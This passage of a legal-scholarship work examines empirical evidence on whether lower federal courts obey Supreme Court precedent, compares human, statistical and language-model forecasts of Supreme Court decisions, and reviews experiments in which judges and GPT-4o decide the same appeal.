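*Khan*, *Barnette* and *Slaughter* all reached the Supreme Court, as very few cases do, so they are a poor guide to how lower courts ordinarily treat a precedent that the justices have turned against. Bradley and Grove instead sampled appeals court decisions on three such precedents: the *Lemon* test for church-and-state cases, the *Bivens* remedy against federal officers, and *Chevron* deference to agencies.

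### Three precedents out of favor

For each precedent, Bradley and Grove searched a legal database for decisions by the courts of appeals, sorted the results by date and coded cases taken at regular intervals from the list. They recorded whether the court applied the doctrine (or, for *Bivens*, accepted the claim) and which party's president had nominated each judge.

| Precedent | Decisions found | Decisions coded | What the courts did |
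|---|---|---|---|
| *Lemon* | 366, from 1971 to 2023 | Every fifth | Applied the test steadily until the Supreme Court rejected it in 2022 |
| *Bivens* | 1,610, from 1971 to 2023 | Every tenth to 2014, then every fifth | Accepted a smaller share of claims from the mid-1990s, and far fewer claims after 2017 |
| *Chevron* | 288, from 2013 to 2023 | Every fifth | Kept deferring to agencies until about 2021, then did so less often |

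Bradley and Grove chart the results by year and rely on the trends rather than an overall percentage. This is sensible because coding every fifth *Lemon* decision gives only about 73 cases over half a century.

The *Lemon* result is the clearest. Appointees of both parties kept applying the test for decades while justices attacked it. Some of these judges shared the justices' complaints, so agreement with the test cannot fully explain why they applied it. Fear of reversal is also a poor explanation, because a judge who worried about hostile justices had a reason to drop the test. The search found only opinions that mentioned *Lemon*, so it missed any case that a court quietly decided on some other basis.

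*Bivens* is harder to interpret. Until the mid-1990s, appeals courts allowed claims very different from the drug search in the original case. In 1991, for example, the Eighth Circuit let a former Agriculture Department employee challenge his dismissal under the First Amendment. The number of cases then rose sharply and the success rate fell, although the Supreme Court did not change the legal test until 2017. Judges may have been predicting that the justices would reject such claims, but they may instead have been following precedent, because the Court had already rejected a string of them in binding decisions. Many claims also failed for other reasons, such as a missed deadline, and a surge of weak claims would lower the success rate even if no judge changed her approach.

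The case of one prisoner, Charles Mack, is easier to interpret. He alleged that he lost his prison shop job because he had complained about mistreatment by officers. The Third Circuit held in 2011, and again in 2016, that he could sue the officers under *Bivens*. In 2020 it held that he could not, because the Supreme Court had announced a stricter test in 2017. By 2016 the justices had been rejecting *Bivens* claims for more than thirty years, so a court that only predicted their votes would probably have ruled against Mack from the start.

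Judges could still disagree about what obedience required under the stricter test, which depends on whether a claim differs meaningfully from earlier ones. In 2021, the Fifth Circuit rejected a claim against an agent accused of threatening to shoot a man in a parking lot, partly because the search in *Bivens* took place in a home. Two years later, the Seventh Circuit allowed a claim by a man who said an agent had punched him in a hotel lobby, calling the difference between a hotel and a home trivial. Both courts thought they were following the Supreme Court, so a researcher who counted only open refusals would record both as fully compliant.

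The late decline of *Chevron* may have begun with the government's lawyers. Bradley and Grove suggest that the government cited the doctrine less often, perhaps because it knew the justices disliked it. If so, its lawyers were making the kind of prediction Holmes expected of lawyers, and judges saw fewer *Chevron* arguments as a result.

Bradley and Grove conclude that lower courts mostly treat existing decisions as law and rarely try to predict the next one. The hierarchy theory requires this, as does the error-cost argument for a fixed rule. The uniformity argument also requires it as long as most other courts comply. The finding therefore does not help much in choosing among those three, but it suggests that few judges act on a pure version of the prediction theory.

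### Why obedience is a puzzle

Many political scientists assume that judges have policy goals of their own, which makes lower courts' obedience surprising. Their principal-agent models come from the study of firms, where a boss (the principal) cannot fully watch an employee (the agent). In the court version, the Supreme Court is the principal and the lower courts are its agents.

*Strategic Defiance and Compliance in the U.S. Courts of Appeals* (2010), by Westerland, Segal and colleagues, gives a simple model of how a lower court's preferences can differ from the Supreme Court's. The Supreme Court prefers policy *θ*, and lower courts apply policy *x*. The Court's satisfaction is −(*x* − *θ*)², which is highest when *x* equals *θ*. The lower court's satisfaction is −(*x* − *θ* − *β*)², which is highest when *x* equals *θ* + *β*, so *β* measures how far its preferences differ from the Court's.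 Suppose *x* is how intrusive a police search may be, on a scale from 0 to 10. If the Court prefers 4 and *β* is 2, the lower court prefers 6 and will allow searches up to 6 unless something deters it.

*The Judicial Hierarchy* reports that a long line of studies has found widespread compliance by lower courts, even though the justices cannot cut a lower-court judge's pay or fire her, as a company could with an employee. They can reverse her, but they rarely get the chance. According to Devins and Klein, in *The Vanishing Common Law Judge?* (2017), the Supreme Court heard 67 appeals from the federal courts of appeals in its 2014 Term, when those courts decided about 54,000 cases, or about one in 800. If the Court picked cases at random and reversed every defiant ruling it found, a judge who cared only about results and reversals would obey only if a reversal bothered her about 800 times as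 much as applying a rule she disliked.

One answer is that the justices choose cases selectively. *The Judicial Hierarchy* describes an influential model of strategic auditing in which the higher court can see some of the facts of a case but has to spend time on review to learn the rest. It therefore reviews the rulings that look most suspicious, such as a liberal ruling by a very liberal court. If the justices could narrow the 54,000 decisions to 500 suspicious ones and review 67 of those, a suspicious ruling's chance of review would rise to about 13%. The scholars who proposed the model found support for it in search-and-seizure cases.

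In other models, lower courts face further pressures to obey. If the Court reviews whichever lower court is least obedient, each court has a reason to be slightly more obedient than the others. A judge on a three-member panel can also draw attention to colleagues' defiance by dissenting.

Trial judges can avoid a precedent through their findings of fact, because appeals courts mostly review legal rulings. A judge who dislikes a strict rule about car searches can find that the driver consented. Her opinion will then apply the precedent correctly, and neither an auditor nor a researcher will easily see that she has avoided it.

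These models can explain obedience without supposing that any judge believes in a duty to obey. If judges do believe in one, there is much less of a puzzle. The possible explanations lead to different expectations about what researchers should find:

| Why judges comply | What researchers should see |
|---|---|
| Duty | Judges follow precedents they dislike, even when review is unlikely |
| Fear of reversal | Judges comply more when review is likely, and they watch the current justices more closely than old opinions |
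| Agreement | Judges comply less with precedents that are further from their own politics |

Judges may also comply to save effort, as the team models suggest, and most of them probably have more than one reason.

### Do lower courts follow the current justices?

Westerland and colleagues randomly sampled 500 Supreme Court decisions from the 1953 to 1990 Terms. They tracked how the courts of appeals treated these precedents through 2000 using Shepard's Citations, a service whose editors label how each later case treats an earlier one. Of more than 10,000 treatments, about 50% complied with the precedent, 21% were neutral and 29% deviated from it.

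In most of the deviations, the court distinguished the precedent, meaning that it found a relevant difference between the two cases. An obedient judge does this whenever a precedent does not apply, so the 29% is not a rate of disobedience.

Westerland and colleagues placed judges and justices on a single scale from liberal to conservative. When the current Supreme Court was close on that scale to the Court that had issued the precedent, an appeals panel had a 54% chance of treating the precedent favorably and about a 25% chance of deviating from it. When the two Courts were very far apart, the chances were about 41% and 37%. The panel's own politics made no detectable difference.

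Liberal and conservative panels behaved alike, which counts against agreement as the explanation. Westerland and colleagues infer that the courts of appeals are faithful agents of the current justices. If they are right, this is the best evidence from ordinary cases that lower courts behave as they should under the prediction and proxy theories, and it seems to conflict with Bradley and Grove's findings.

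The conflict is probably smaller than it looks. The drop from 54% to 41% compares the two ends of the scale. Westerland and colleagues estimate that a typical difference between Courts (one standard deviation) lowers the chance of favorable treatment by only two or three percentage points. A more conservative Court also makes more conservative law. It may narrow an old liberal precedent in binding decisions, which lower courts must then apply whatever they expect the justices to do next. The study controlled for how often the Court had treated a precedent well or badly, but those counts don't reflect what the decisions held.

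The two studies also measured different things. Bradley and Grove asked whether courts still used a doctrine, while Westerland and colleagues counted every case in which a court distinguished the precedent. Lower courts may well read an unpopular precedent narrowly in doubtful cases and still apply it where it clearly controls.

Judges who use the justices' ideology to guess their preferences can guess wrong. *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966) requires police to warn suspects of their rights before questioning them in custody. In 1999, the Fourth Circuit refused to apply it in *United States v. Dickerson*. The Supreme Court was by then far more conservative than the one that decided *Miranda*, and Westerland and colleagues present the refusal as conforming to the newer Court's preferences. But in 2000 the Supreme Court reversed the Fourth Circuit and kept *Miranda*.

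One of their results does not fit the principal-agent model. If a circuit had never treated a precedent favorably, a panel there had a 43% chance of doing so. After ten favorable treatments the chance was 64%, and after thirty it was over 91%. Judges who answered only to the current justices would have no reason to care what their own court had said before. A duty to follow precedent easily explains this pattern, because a panel must follow its own circuit's earlier decisions. Some of the pattern may reflect the precedents themselves, though, since a clear and widely applicable precedent will attract favorable treatment from the start and continue to do so. Westerland and colleagues suggest that the Supreme Court may deliberately leave circuits some freedom to work out what a new precedent means.

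### The evidence on fear of reversal

Principal-agent models usually assume that judges dislike reversal enough to change their rulings, but the evidence for this is thin. Bradley and Grove cite a 2003 study by David Klein and Robert Hume, which suggests that fear of reversal is not the main reason courts of appeals comply with the Supreme Court. In an earlier book on those courts, Klein reported little sign that judges anticipated the justices and "essentially no evidence" that fear of reversal made them do so. Caminker relied on anecdotes that lower-court judges dislike reversal, and Posner, who sat on a court of appeals, has also written that they do. These claims could all be true, because a judge may hate reversal and still ignore a one-in-800 risk of it.

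Fear of reversal is more plausible in the district courts, because a court of appeals must hear any proper appeal from a final judgment. Devins and Klein count roughly one new appeal for every six or seven cases that district courts decide. Boyd and Spriggs (2009), in *An Examination of Strategic Anticipation of Appellate Court Preferences*, argue that some trial judges also have reason to please the court above because they hope to be promoted to it. If they are right, a conservative trial judge would treat a liberal precedent more favorably when her court of appeals is liberal than when it is conservative.

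Over the long term, however, district judges became much more deferential while the appeals courts got busier. The courts of appeals received 2,950 cases in 1932 and 57,501 in 2012. Devins and Klein reason that this growth should have made district judges feel safer from reversal, because reversing a trial judge takes more work than affirming her.

### Evidence from random assignment

Two courts can reach the same result without either influencing the other. If judges throughout a region become more sympathetic to workers, both the court of appeals and the trial courts will rule for workers more often, and the trial courts will look obedient. Chen, Frankenreiter and Yeh (2016), in *Judicial Compliance in District Courts*, dealt with this problem by using the random assignment of federal judges to appeals. Some judges are more sympathetic to workers than others, so the direction of a new precedent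 depends partly on chance.

Chen and colleagues studied lower-court cases that were already under way when the higher court ruled and ended later, so nobody had filed them in response to the ruling. They found that lower courts were 29 to 37 percentage points more likely to rule the way the higher court had. For example, if workers would win 40% of pending cases after an appeals decision for employers, they would win 69% to 77% after a decision for workers. The effect appeared when the two cases were in the same area of legal doctrine and when the higher court had decided the merits of its case.

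This is the strongest evidence that higher-court decisions change what lower courts do. Shared politics cannot easily explain the result, because the appeals judges were selected at random, regardless of the lower courts' politics. However, some trial judges may have followed the new opinion because it convinced them, rather than obeying it against their own judgment.

Chen and colleagues conclude that judges are motivated by a wish to follow the law, and not only by policy preferences. They also find that reversals by the higher court had no significant effect. This makes fear of reversal a less likely explanation, since a judge who feared it should react most to seeing her colleagues reversed. Fear is still possible, because a trial judge can also learn what the court of appeals wants from a decision that affirms, and then comply to avoid being reversed herself.

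The result also fits several theories. A new appeals court decision is binding law and usually the best available evidence of how that court will rule next, so a judge who obeys precedent and a judge who predicts the court's rulings will both follow it. Researchers can tell the two apart only when binding precedent and the predicted ruling differ, as they did for *Lemon*.

### Eighty years of district court opinions

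District judges used to be less deferential, at least in what they wrote. Devins and Klein sampled 1,800 district court decisions, 200 from every tenth year between 1932 and 2012. They used Shepard's labels to compare how often judges followed a higher court's precedent with how often they resisted it by distinguishing, questioning, limiting or criticizing it. They left out neutral citations. The table gives their figures for five of the nine years.

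| Year | Resisted their court of appeals | Resisted the Supreme Court |
|---|---|---|
| 1932 | 8 of 18 (44%) | 35 of 58 (60%) |
| 1962 | 13 of 19 (68%) | 25 of 49 (51%) |
| 1982 | 14 of 37 (38%) | 18 of 58 (31%) |
| 2002 | 16 of 126 (13%) | 23 of 88 (26%) |
| 2012 | 10 of 167 (6%) | 7 of 92 (8%) |

The early counts are small, so any one percentage is rough, but the decline is too large to be sampling error. For precedents from the courts of appeals, the decline remained after Devins and Klein controlled for the age of the precedent, the type of case, the judges' political parties and the courts' workloads. Separate citation data show a similar decline in how often the courts of appeals resisted the Supreme Court. That resistance was already falling by 1982, seven years before *Rodriguez de Quijas*, so the rule in that case cannot have started the trend.

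It is less clear that judges became more obedient. Devins and Klein suggest causes including heavier caseloads, more law clerks, the growth of federal regulation, the Supreme Court's increasing emphasis on hierarchy, and changes in legal research. The changes in research affect how to read the table, because a judge in 1932 might have struggled to find an appeals decision that matched her case, while a clerk in 2012 could find one in minutes. If judges now cite closer matches, they will follow more of the precedents they discuss even if their attitude to authority has not changed.

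Judges today seem to defer more than the duty requires. Devins and Klein found that lower courts rarely set aside a higher court's language as dicta, doing so in about one case in 4,000 in the federal courts of appeals and one in 2,000 in the district courts. The hierarchy theory gives a judge no reason to follow dicta she disagrees with, but the prediction theory does, because a remark in an opinion is good evidence of what the higher court thinks. Following dicta also saves judges the work of deciding which parts of an opinion are binding.

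Studies of the precedents that judges discuss can miss the ones they leave out. Boyd and Spriggs counted how district courts used each of the 2,274 opinions that the Supreme Court issued in its 1969 to 1985 Terms. They did this for each of twelve circuits and each year through 2005, which gave them 722,410 observations. District courts were less likely to cite or follow a precedent the further it was from their own politics. Devins and Klein found no such effect on whether judges followed or resisted the circuit precedents they discussed.

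The difference may be due to sample size, since Devins and Klein analyzed only 503 treatments of circuit precedents. Or it may be that judges rarely argue with a precedent they dislike and instead rely on a different one. If so, agreement affects which precedents they use more than what they say about them, and the 6% and 8% in the table understate how much judges resist.

### Why practice cannot settle the question

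Even if better studies proved that nearly all judges obey higher courts, and do so from a sense of duty, the judges could be wrong about their duty. The legal scholar Robert Cover studied judges before the Civil War who opposed slavery but felt bound to enforce the Fugitive Slave Act, which required the return of people who had escaped. A researcher who coded the decisions of those who enforced it would have found high compliance and a strong sense of duty, but counting their rulings could not settle the moral and legal question of whether they should have complied.

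Lower courts' practice also changes, so an argument that uses the habits of 2012 to justify near-total deference would seem to justify a good deal of independence in 1962. Some of that earlier independence was useful. In *United States v. Arnold, Schwinn & Co.* (1967), the Supreme Court sharply limited manufacturers' power to control where and to whom dealers resold their goods. By Devins and Klein's count, lower courts had distinguished the case 35 times and followed it 23 times by the end of 1976. The Court overruled it in 1977 and mentioned the lower courts' efforts to limit its reach when explaining why it was reconsidering the case.

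Findings about practice can still support or weaken a premise in an argument for the duty. The uniformity argument gives a judge more reason to follow a precedent when most other judges do, so evidence of high compliance strengthens that argument. Anyone who defends the duty by appealing to long practice has to explain why, as recently as 1972, district judges resisted about half of the precedents they discussed. A defender can reply that most of these judges distinguished the precedents, which the duty has always allowed.

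None of these studies tested the error-cost claim that judges who feel free to depart from precedent make more mistakes. The district judges of 1962 seem to have felt freer than those of 2012, so comparing them would be a natural test, but Shepard's labels show only how a judge treated a precedent, not whether she decided the case correctly.

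## Forecasting tests and a survey of judges

Lower-court judges rarely act on predictions of the Supreme Court's next ruling, perhaps because the predictions would often be wrong. For more than twenty years, researchers have measured how well lawyers, statistical models, crowds and language models can forecast the Court's decisions. The best forecasters now get about four cases in five right, but this doesn't show that forecasts are accurate enough for the prediction theory. Nearly all the tests involve predicting who will win a case that the justices have already agreed to hear, which is not what a lower-court judge who doubts a precedent needs to know.

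### Experts, a statistical model and a crowd

In *Forecasting Supreme Court Decisions*, Epstein (2004) describes how two political scientists and two legal academics tried to forecast every vote and outcome in the Court's 2002 Term. Their statistical model used only six facts about each case, such as the circuit it came from, the type of party appealing, and whether the ruling below was liberal or conservative. They compared its forecasts with those of 71 law professors and 12 appellate lawyers, who forecast only cases in their own fields. According to Stiglitz, the model got 75% of the cases right and the experts 59%. Using the experts' majority view on each case raised their score to 66%.

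The experts and the model each predicted about 67% or 68% of individual votes correctly. A forecaster who gets eight of the nine votes right in a 5–4 case can still pick the wrong winner, so it matters a great deal which votes the forecaster gets wrong.

The Court was also easier to predict than most, because the same nine justices had served together since 1994. *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (2016) points out that the model works only for those nine. The paper's own model can handle changes in membership, and it correctly predicted 70% of case outcomes and 72% of justices' votes over nearly two centuries of decisions.

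Crowds did better in Katz, Bommarito and Blackman's *Crowdsourcing Accurately and Robustly Predicts Supreme Court Decisions*, which analyzed more than 600,000 predictions by over 7,000 players of FantasySCOTUS, an online forecasting game. They tried more than 275,000 ways of combining the forecasts and reached 80.8% accuracy on cases, though trying so many may have inflated that figure. Josh Blackman, who founded the game, writes in *Justice Alito* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that its best players got up to 85% right, though with thousands of players, some of the top scores will be due to luck.

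### How Stiglitz trained and tested his model

Stiglitz took Llama 3.1, an open language model with 70 billion parameters, and trained it further on Supreme Court cases to estimate the probability that a given justice would vote to reverse. For each case he collected the lower court's decision, the briefs and the transcript of oral argument. He used other language models to extract information from these documents, including what was legally at stake and how often each justice questioned each side.

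He trained it on the 2010 to 2023 Terms and tested it on the 2024 Term. This is a stricter test than splitting the cases at random, because cases from the same term share a political mood, so training on some of them would help the model predict the others. To forecast a case, he simulated the nine votes 10,000 times, allowing for the justices' tendency to vote together, and counted how often a majority voted to reverse.

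| Forecaster | Term | Cases right | Votes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal experts, individually | 2002 | 59% | 68% |
| Statistical model using six facts | 2002 | 75% | 67% |
| FantasySCOTUS crowd | 2024 | 76% | About 80% |
| Stiglitz's model | 2024 | 82% | 74% |
| The same model without oral argument | 2024 | 71% | 70% |
| Always predicting reversal | 2024 | 73% | 65% |

The last row matters most for judging the others. The justices mostly take cases they suspect the lower court got wrong, so someone who knows nothing about a case can predict reversal and usually be right. When Stiglitz ran the two older statistical models on the 2024 Term, using only what was known by the time of argument, they scored 72% and 73%, no better than always predicting reversal.

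Stiglitz's model beat the simple rule of always predicting reversal, but by only five cases. The Court reversed 41 of the 56 cases tested and affirmed 15, and the model predicted 46 correctly. It predicted that the Court would affirm in just nine cases and was right in seven, which accounts for its whole advantage over the simple rule. Coin flips would get at least seven of nine right about 9% of the time. The result is therefore promising but far from conclusive, and Stiglitz himself urges caution about the small sample.

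The model was weakest at predicting affirmances. It missed eight of the 15, including five of the six unanimous ones. It apparently defaulted to reversal, the more common outcome, when the case materials contained little useful information.

It was better at estimating its own chance of error. Whenever it put the chance of an outcome at 75% or more, that outcome occurred. But its average forecast was a 65% chance of reversal, with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. If the forecasts follow a bell curve, which fits the data, about 14 of the 56 reached 75% confidence and fewer than three reached 90%. A judge who required 90% confidence before acting on a forecast could therefore rarely act on one.

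Stiglitz kept the 2024 Term out of his own training data, but outcomes could still have leaked into the forecasts if the language models that extracted information from the filings had been trained on some of the decisions. He has been posting forecasts of the following term before the Court rules, which is a cleaner test.

### Which cases were hard to predict

The model did worst on criminal procedure, where it got six of ten cases right. It got 12 of 16 right on economic activity, 11 of 12 on judicial power and all eight on civil rights. These samples are tiny, but if the pattern holds, it is a problem for a judge who decides by predicting higher courts' rulings, because criminal cases are a large part of what trial courts do.

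Stiglitz suggests that judges may have more discretion in criminal procedure, or that defendants facing prison may press weak and unusual arguments that a company would drop. Either would make decisions harder to forecast.

The model often predicted controversial cases correctly. It got 90% of the cases decided in June right, when the Court tends to issue its most contentious decisions. It got 89% right when the justices split 6–3, often along ideological lines, but only 60% when they split 7–2. The model seems to have been best at predicting cases that divided the justices along familiar political lines. Recognizing those divisions may be enough to forecast a winner, but Dorf's objection to treating predictions as law is most pressing when they rest on this kind of evidence.

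### General language models and the problem of memory

General-purpose language models can also forecast cases without special training. In a 2026 paper that Stiglitz cites, Amit Haim and colleagues prompted several models to forecast the 2023 Term, and the models' accuracy on cases ranged from 76% to 82%. The human crowd did slightly better that term.

In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every case argued in the 2025 Term. Some forecasts were surprisingly accurate, but Stillwell and Harrington concluded that the usual scores overstated the models' ability. Much of the accuracy on individual justices came from the justices' ordinary ideological alignment, not from analysis of the case. The models also predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court resolved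 on narrow, technical grounds.

Newer models have replaced those four, but testing them on old cases has a different problem: they may have been trained on the decisions. Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, gave ten recent models the facts and the main legal question from 110 divided Supreme Court cases, all decided by June 2025. Without any information about the judge, the models chose the Court's answer 91% of the time. The models were then given a profile of one unnamed justice's legal philosophy, based on earlier opinions, and asked to predict that justice's answer. They were right 62% of the time, compared with the 50% they would have scored by ignoring the profile. Their accuracy was 83% for justices who wrote majority opinions but only 41% for justices who wrote dissents.

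The 91% should not count as a forecasting record, because it is well above the best results on unseen cases and the models had probably memorized many of the outcomes. Memorization would also explain why they had such trouble with dissenters, since a memorized outcome would pull a model's prediction toward the winning side even for a justice who voted the other way. The majority's answers may instead have been more convincing to the models.

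Less famous cases may better show what models can do without such help. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) tested three models, now well out of date, on short summaries of cases that had divided the judges who decided them. The models' answers matched the court's decision between 46% and 54% of the time, about as often as random guesses would. Their answers matched one another more often than they matched the court's, so a judge who consulted all three would have gained less than three independent opinions.

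Studies of other courts have a similar problem. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) warns that many of them train models on judicial texts written after the decision, so the models classify known outcomes rather than forecast. Telling a model to ignore later events does not reliably help. In an example from *TEMPO* (2026), a model had to predict the outcome of a Social Security dispute using only information available by June 4, 2018. Three of the six pieces of evidence it listed were court events dated after that.

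The safest test is to record a forecast before the decision. *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) concerned police use of a geofence warrant, which obtains location records for phones that were near a crime. *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?* (Feldman 2026) reports that press coverage after oral argument suggested the government would win. In an experiment in the National Law Review, three commercial legal AI tools were given the case materials, and all three predicted that the Court would reverse the ruling against Chatrie. The Court held 6–3 that obtaining his location records was a search, as he had argued. The tools picked the right side, although two predicted a 5–4 vote and the other 7–2. But this is only one case, and anyone who always predicted reversal would have made the same forecast.

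### Why the scores do not carry over to lower courts

A court of appeals cannot assume that the justices would reverse most of the rulings it sees. Suppose the justices would reverse one in ten of the courts of appeals' decisions in a year if they heard them all. Always predicting reversal would then be right 10% of the time, compared with 73% in the cases the Court chose to hear. A model trained on the chosen cases would overestimate the chance of reversal in the others.

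Most lower-court cases, however, are easier than the Supreme Court's. Stiglitz thinks the Court's cases are probably the least predictable in the legal system, and he expects that forecasters could do well in the courts of appeals, which decide more cases and are more tightly bound by precedent. He may be right, but when precedent makes a case easy to predict, predicting the higher court's decision and following precedent usually lead to the same ruling. High accuracy in those cases is therefore weak evidence of how accurate forecasts would be in cases where the prediction theory would change the ruling.

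The lower-court judge also has less information. Stiglitz's model used the ruling under review, the Supreme Court briefs and the justices' questions at oral argument, none of which exist when a trial judge decides a case. Without the questions from oral argument, the model predicted 40 of 56 cases correctly, one fewer than it would have by always predicting reversal. Its accuracy in predicting Justice Neil Gorsuch's votes fell to about 55%.

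Outcomes are also harder to predict further ahead. The model forecast the term right after those it learned from, with the same nine justices. A trial judge's case may take years to reach the Court, if it gets there at all. Stiglitz warns that a new justice, or a change in the politics of an issue, could make the old patterns less useful.

A judge who can forecast the winner may not know which rule to apply, either. Feldman notes that the questioning in *Louisiana v. Callais*, a voting rights case, revealed the broad direction of the decision but much less about its scope and legal structure. A district judge who correctly foresees that Louisiana will win still has to decide what the law now requires of Georgia. If she expects too broad a ruling, she may dismiss claims that the justices meant to leave alone.

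### Why overrulings are harder to forecast than reversals

The Supreme Court usually reverses a lower court without overruling any precedent, so a good record at forecasting reversals doesn't show that a forecaster can predict overrulings. The Court overrules precedent so rarely that a model has few examples to learn from. This rarity would cause a further problem even if a forecaster were as accurate about overrulings as about reversals.

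Suppose that lawyers doubt 1,000 precedents and that the Court will overrule 50 of them (5%) in the period that matters. A forecaster correctly classifies 82% of the precedents that will be overruled and 82% of those that will survive. It correctly predicts 41 of the 50 overrulings, but it wrongly predicts that 171 of the 950 survivors (18%) will be overruled. Of its 212 predicted overrulings, only 41, or about 19%, are correct.

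Judges who acted on all these predictions would correctly anticipate 41 overrulings but wrongly abandon 171 precedents. Someone who predicted that every precedent would survive would be right 95% of the time, more often than the forecaster, but would miss every overruling. The forecaster would have to be right 95% of the time for even half of the predicted overrulings to come true.

The 5% is an invented figure, and the result depends heavily on it:

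| Share of doubted precedents that the Court will overrule | Share of predicted overrulings that come true |
|---|---|
| 5% | 19% |
| 20% | 53% |
| 50% | 82% |

A judge can therefore predict better by concentrating on precedents in serious danger of being overruled. By the time of *Slaughter*, for example, the chance that the Court would overrule *Humphrey's Executor* was surely far above 5%. But precedents can seem to be in serious danger and still survive.

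In *Health and Hospital Corporation of Marion County v. Talevski* (2023), for example, the family of a man with dementia sued his publicly owned nursing home in Indiana. They said it had violated a federal law on nursing homes by using drugs to restrain him and trying to move him out. Since 1980, the Supreme Court had allowed people to sue state and local officials for violating rights that Congress created in federal spending programs such as Medicaid. The nursing home asked the justices to reconsider that rule.

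Many observers expected the Court to abandon the rule. It had become much less willing to let people sue under federal statutes that did not plainly allow it, and at least four justices must have voted to hear the case. But the Court kept the rule and decided for the family by seven votes to two. A lower-court judge who had acted on that expectation would have dismissed claims by patients and nursing-home residents on a ground that only a small minority of the justices might have accepted.

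One surprise does not prove the forecasters were careless, because events with a 30% chance happen quite often. The observers also had some reason to think the Court was moving in the direction they expected. In *Medina v. Planned Parenthood South Atlantic* (2025), it held 6–3 that a different provision, which lets Medicaid patients choose their doctors, did not give them a right to sue. The justices had restricted such lawsuits but kept the rule that some may go ahead.

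A better forecaster would give a probability and account for how rarely the Court overrules precedents. It would give most precedents in doubt well below a 50% chance of being overruled, so a judge who followed it would apply nearly all of them. Careful prediction would probably lead to much the same rulings as obeying precedent, except for a few precedents like *Humphrey's* or *Albrecht*.

### A survey of sitting judges

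The forecasters in these contests were mostly professors, lawyers, hobbyists and computer models, not lower-court judges. Avery (2022), in *Predicting, Up and Down*, surveyed nearly 200 sitting US judges about legal prediction. He used their answers and an analysis of court decisions to argue that scholars have treated two different tasks as one.

A judge predicts "up" when she forecasts what a later legal decision-maker, such as a prosecutor or a higher court, will do. Avery's example is *Barnette*, the flag-salute case. A judge predicts "down" when she forecasts what the person before her will do, such as whether a defendant will return for trial or commit another crime. Avery's example is *Miller v. Alabama* (2012), in which the Supreme Court restricted sentences of life without parole for juveniles. A judge applying it has to consider whether a teenager is beyond reform.

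Judges get much more feedback when they predict down than when they predict up. A judge who releases 500 defendants before trial can find out within a year or two how many failed to return, but one who predicts that the Supreme Court will overrule a precedent may wait decades for an answer, as Learned Hand's colleagues did in *Spector*. Experience may therefore make judges better at predicting down without making them much better at predicting up.

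A survey of this kind is limited evidence for or against the prediction theory. Two hundred judges are a small part of the American judiciary, and those who respond may be unusually interested in prediction. The Supreme Court has also told lower courts not to anticipate its overrulings, so judges who do have a reason not to admit it. Nor does a survey of judges' opinions about prediction measure how accurately they predict. Researchers could test that by asking judges to forecast pending cases, as the 2002 contest asked professors and lawyers to do.

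### What better forecasting would change

Suppose a model could correctly identify 99% of the precedents the Court will overrule and 99% of those it will keep. If the Court overrules 5% of doubted precedents, about 84% of the predicted overrulings would come true. Most of the harm from mistaken predictions would disappear. If every court used the same public forecast, judges would also no longer reach different results by counting the justices' votes differently, as they did with the *Lemon* test. Judges would then have less reason to wait for the Court under both the error-cost and uniformity arguments.

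Litigants would benefit even if judges ignored the forecasts. Stiglitz expects accurate predictions to help people comply with the law and settle disputes. The court of appeals in Washington, D.C., already tells parties which judges will hear their case about two months before argument, partly in the hope that some will settle.

But more settlements would leave courts with fewer chances to reconsider old rules. Stiglitz's example is *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), which ended legal segregation in public schools. Thurgood Marshall, who argued the case for the families, doubted that a majority of the justices would overrule the 1896 decision that allowed segregation. A model trained on the Court's past decisions would probably have predicted defeat. Marshall went ahead despite his doubts, but a confident forecast of failure might deter a client from doing so.

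Judges could also come to rely too heavily on forecasts. In March 2026, Chief Justice John Roberts worried that ruling against a machine's confident prediction might take "a great deal of courage". Overreliance would be a particular problem on questions that no precedent settles, where the higher court benefits from lower-court judges' independent opinions.

Under the hierarchy theory, even a judge who knows for certain how the justices will vote has no power to cast their votes for them. The prediction theory, by contrast, depends on how much information the justices release. Stiglitz points out that courts could make themselves harder to predict by issuing unsigned opinions or, like the Court of Justice of the European Union, by not publishing dissents. If the Supreme Court did both, forecasters would lose their best evidence about individual justices. A lower-court judge's duty to predict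 would become much harder to carry out, even though the Court's rank and precedents had not changed.

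## Language models as legal subordinates: experiments and what each theory permits

AI systems may come to make some rulings themselves, as well as forecasts for judges to consult. This may happen first in private arbitration, where AI-driven platforms already exist. The law professor Eric Posner made this point in an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* A system that applies rules on someone else's behalf is like a lower court, because it may have to apply a reading of the law that it would reject if it decided the question for itself. Researchers have compared how judges and language models respond to precedent, but the results are weaker evidence about obedience to higher courts than they might seem.

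### One appeal, given to judges and to a language model

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a war crimes appeal adapted from a real one at an international tribunal. The briefs focused on one easily understood question of law. Each judge received one of four versions, which differed in whether the trial court's decision agreed with a weak precedent and whether the defendant was sympathetic. About eight judges read each version.

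The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which judges affirmed the trial court differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. That figure is presumably in percentage points, in which case about seven of the 16 judges in one group would have had to change their votes to close the gap. In a survey, law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and policy but did not mention the defendant's character.

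The sample is too small to show that precedent had no influence. With 16 judges on each side, a difference of less than about 35 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The precedent might have swayed one judge in five without Spamann and Klöhn detecting it.

Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, later compared 31 federal judges with 91 students at elite US law schools. The students' decisions depended strongly on the law and not on sympathy for the defendant, the opposite of the judges' decisions.

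Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same case to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Like the students' decisions, its decisions depended strongly on the precedent and not on how sympathetic the defendant was. They tried several ways of prompting it to decide more like the judges, but none worked. They call it a formalist judge, meaning one that applies legal rules without regard to sympathy or other outside considerations.

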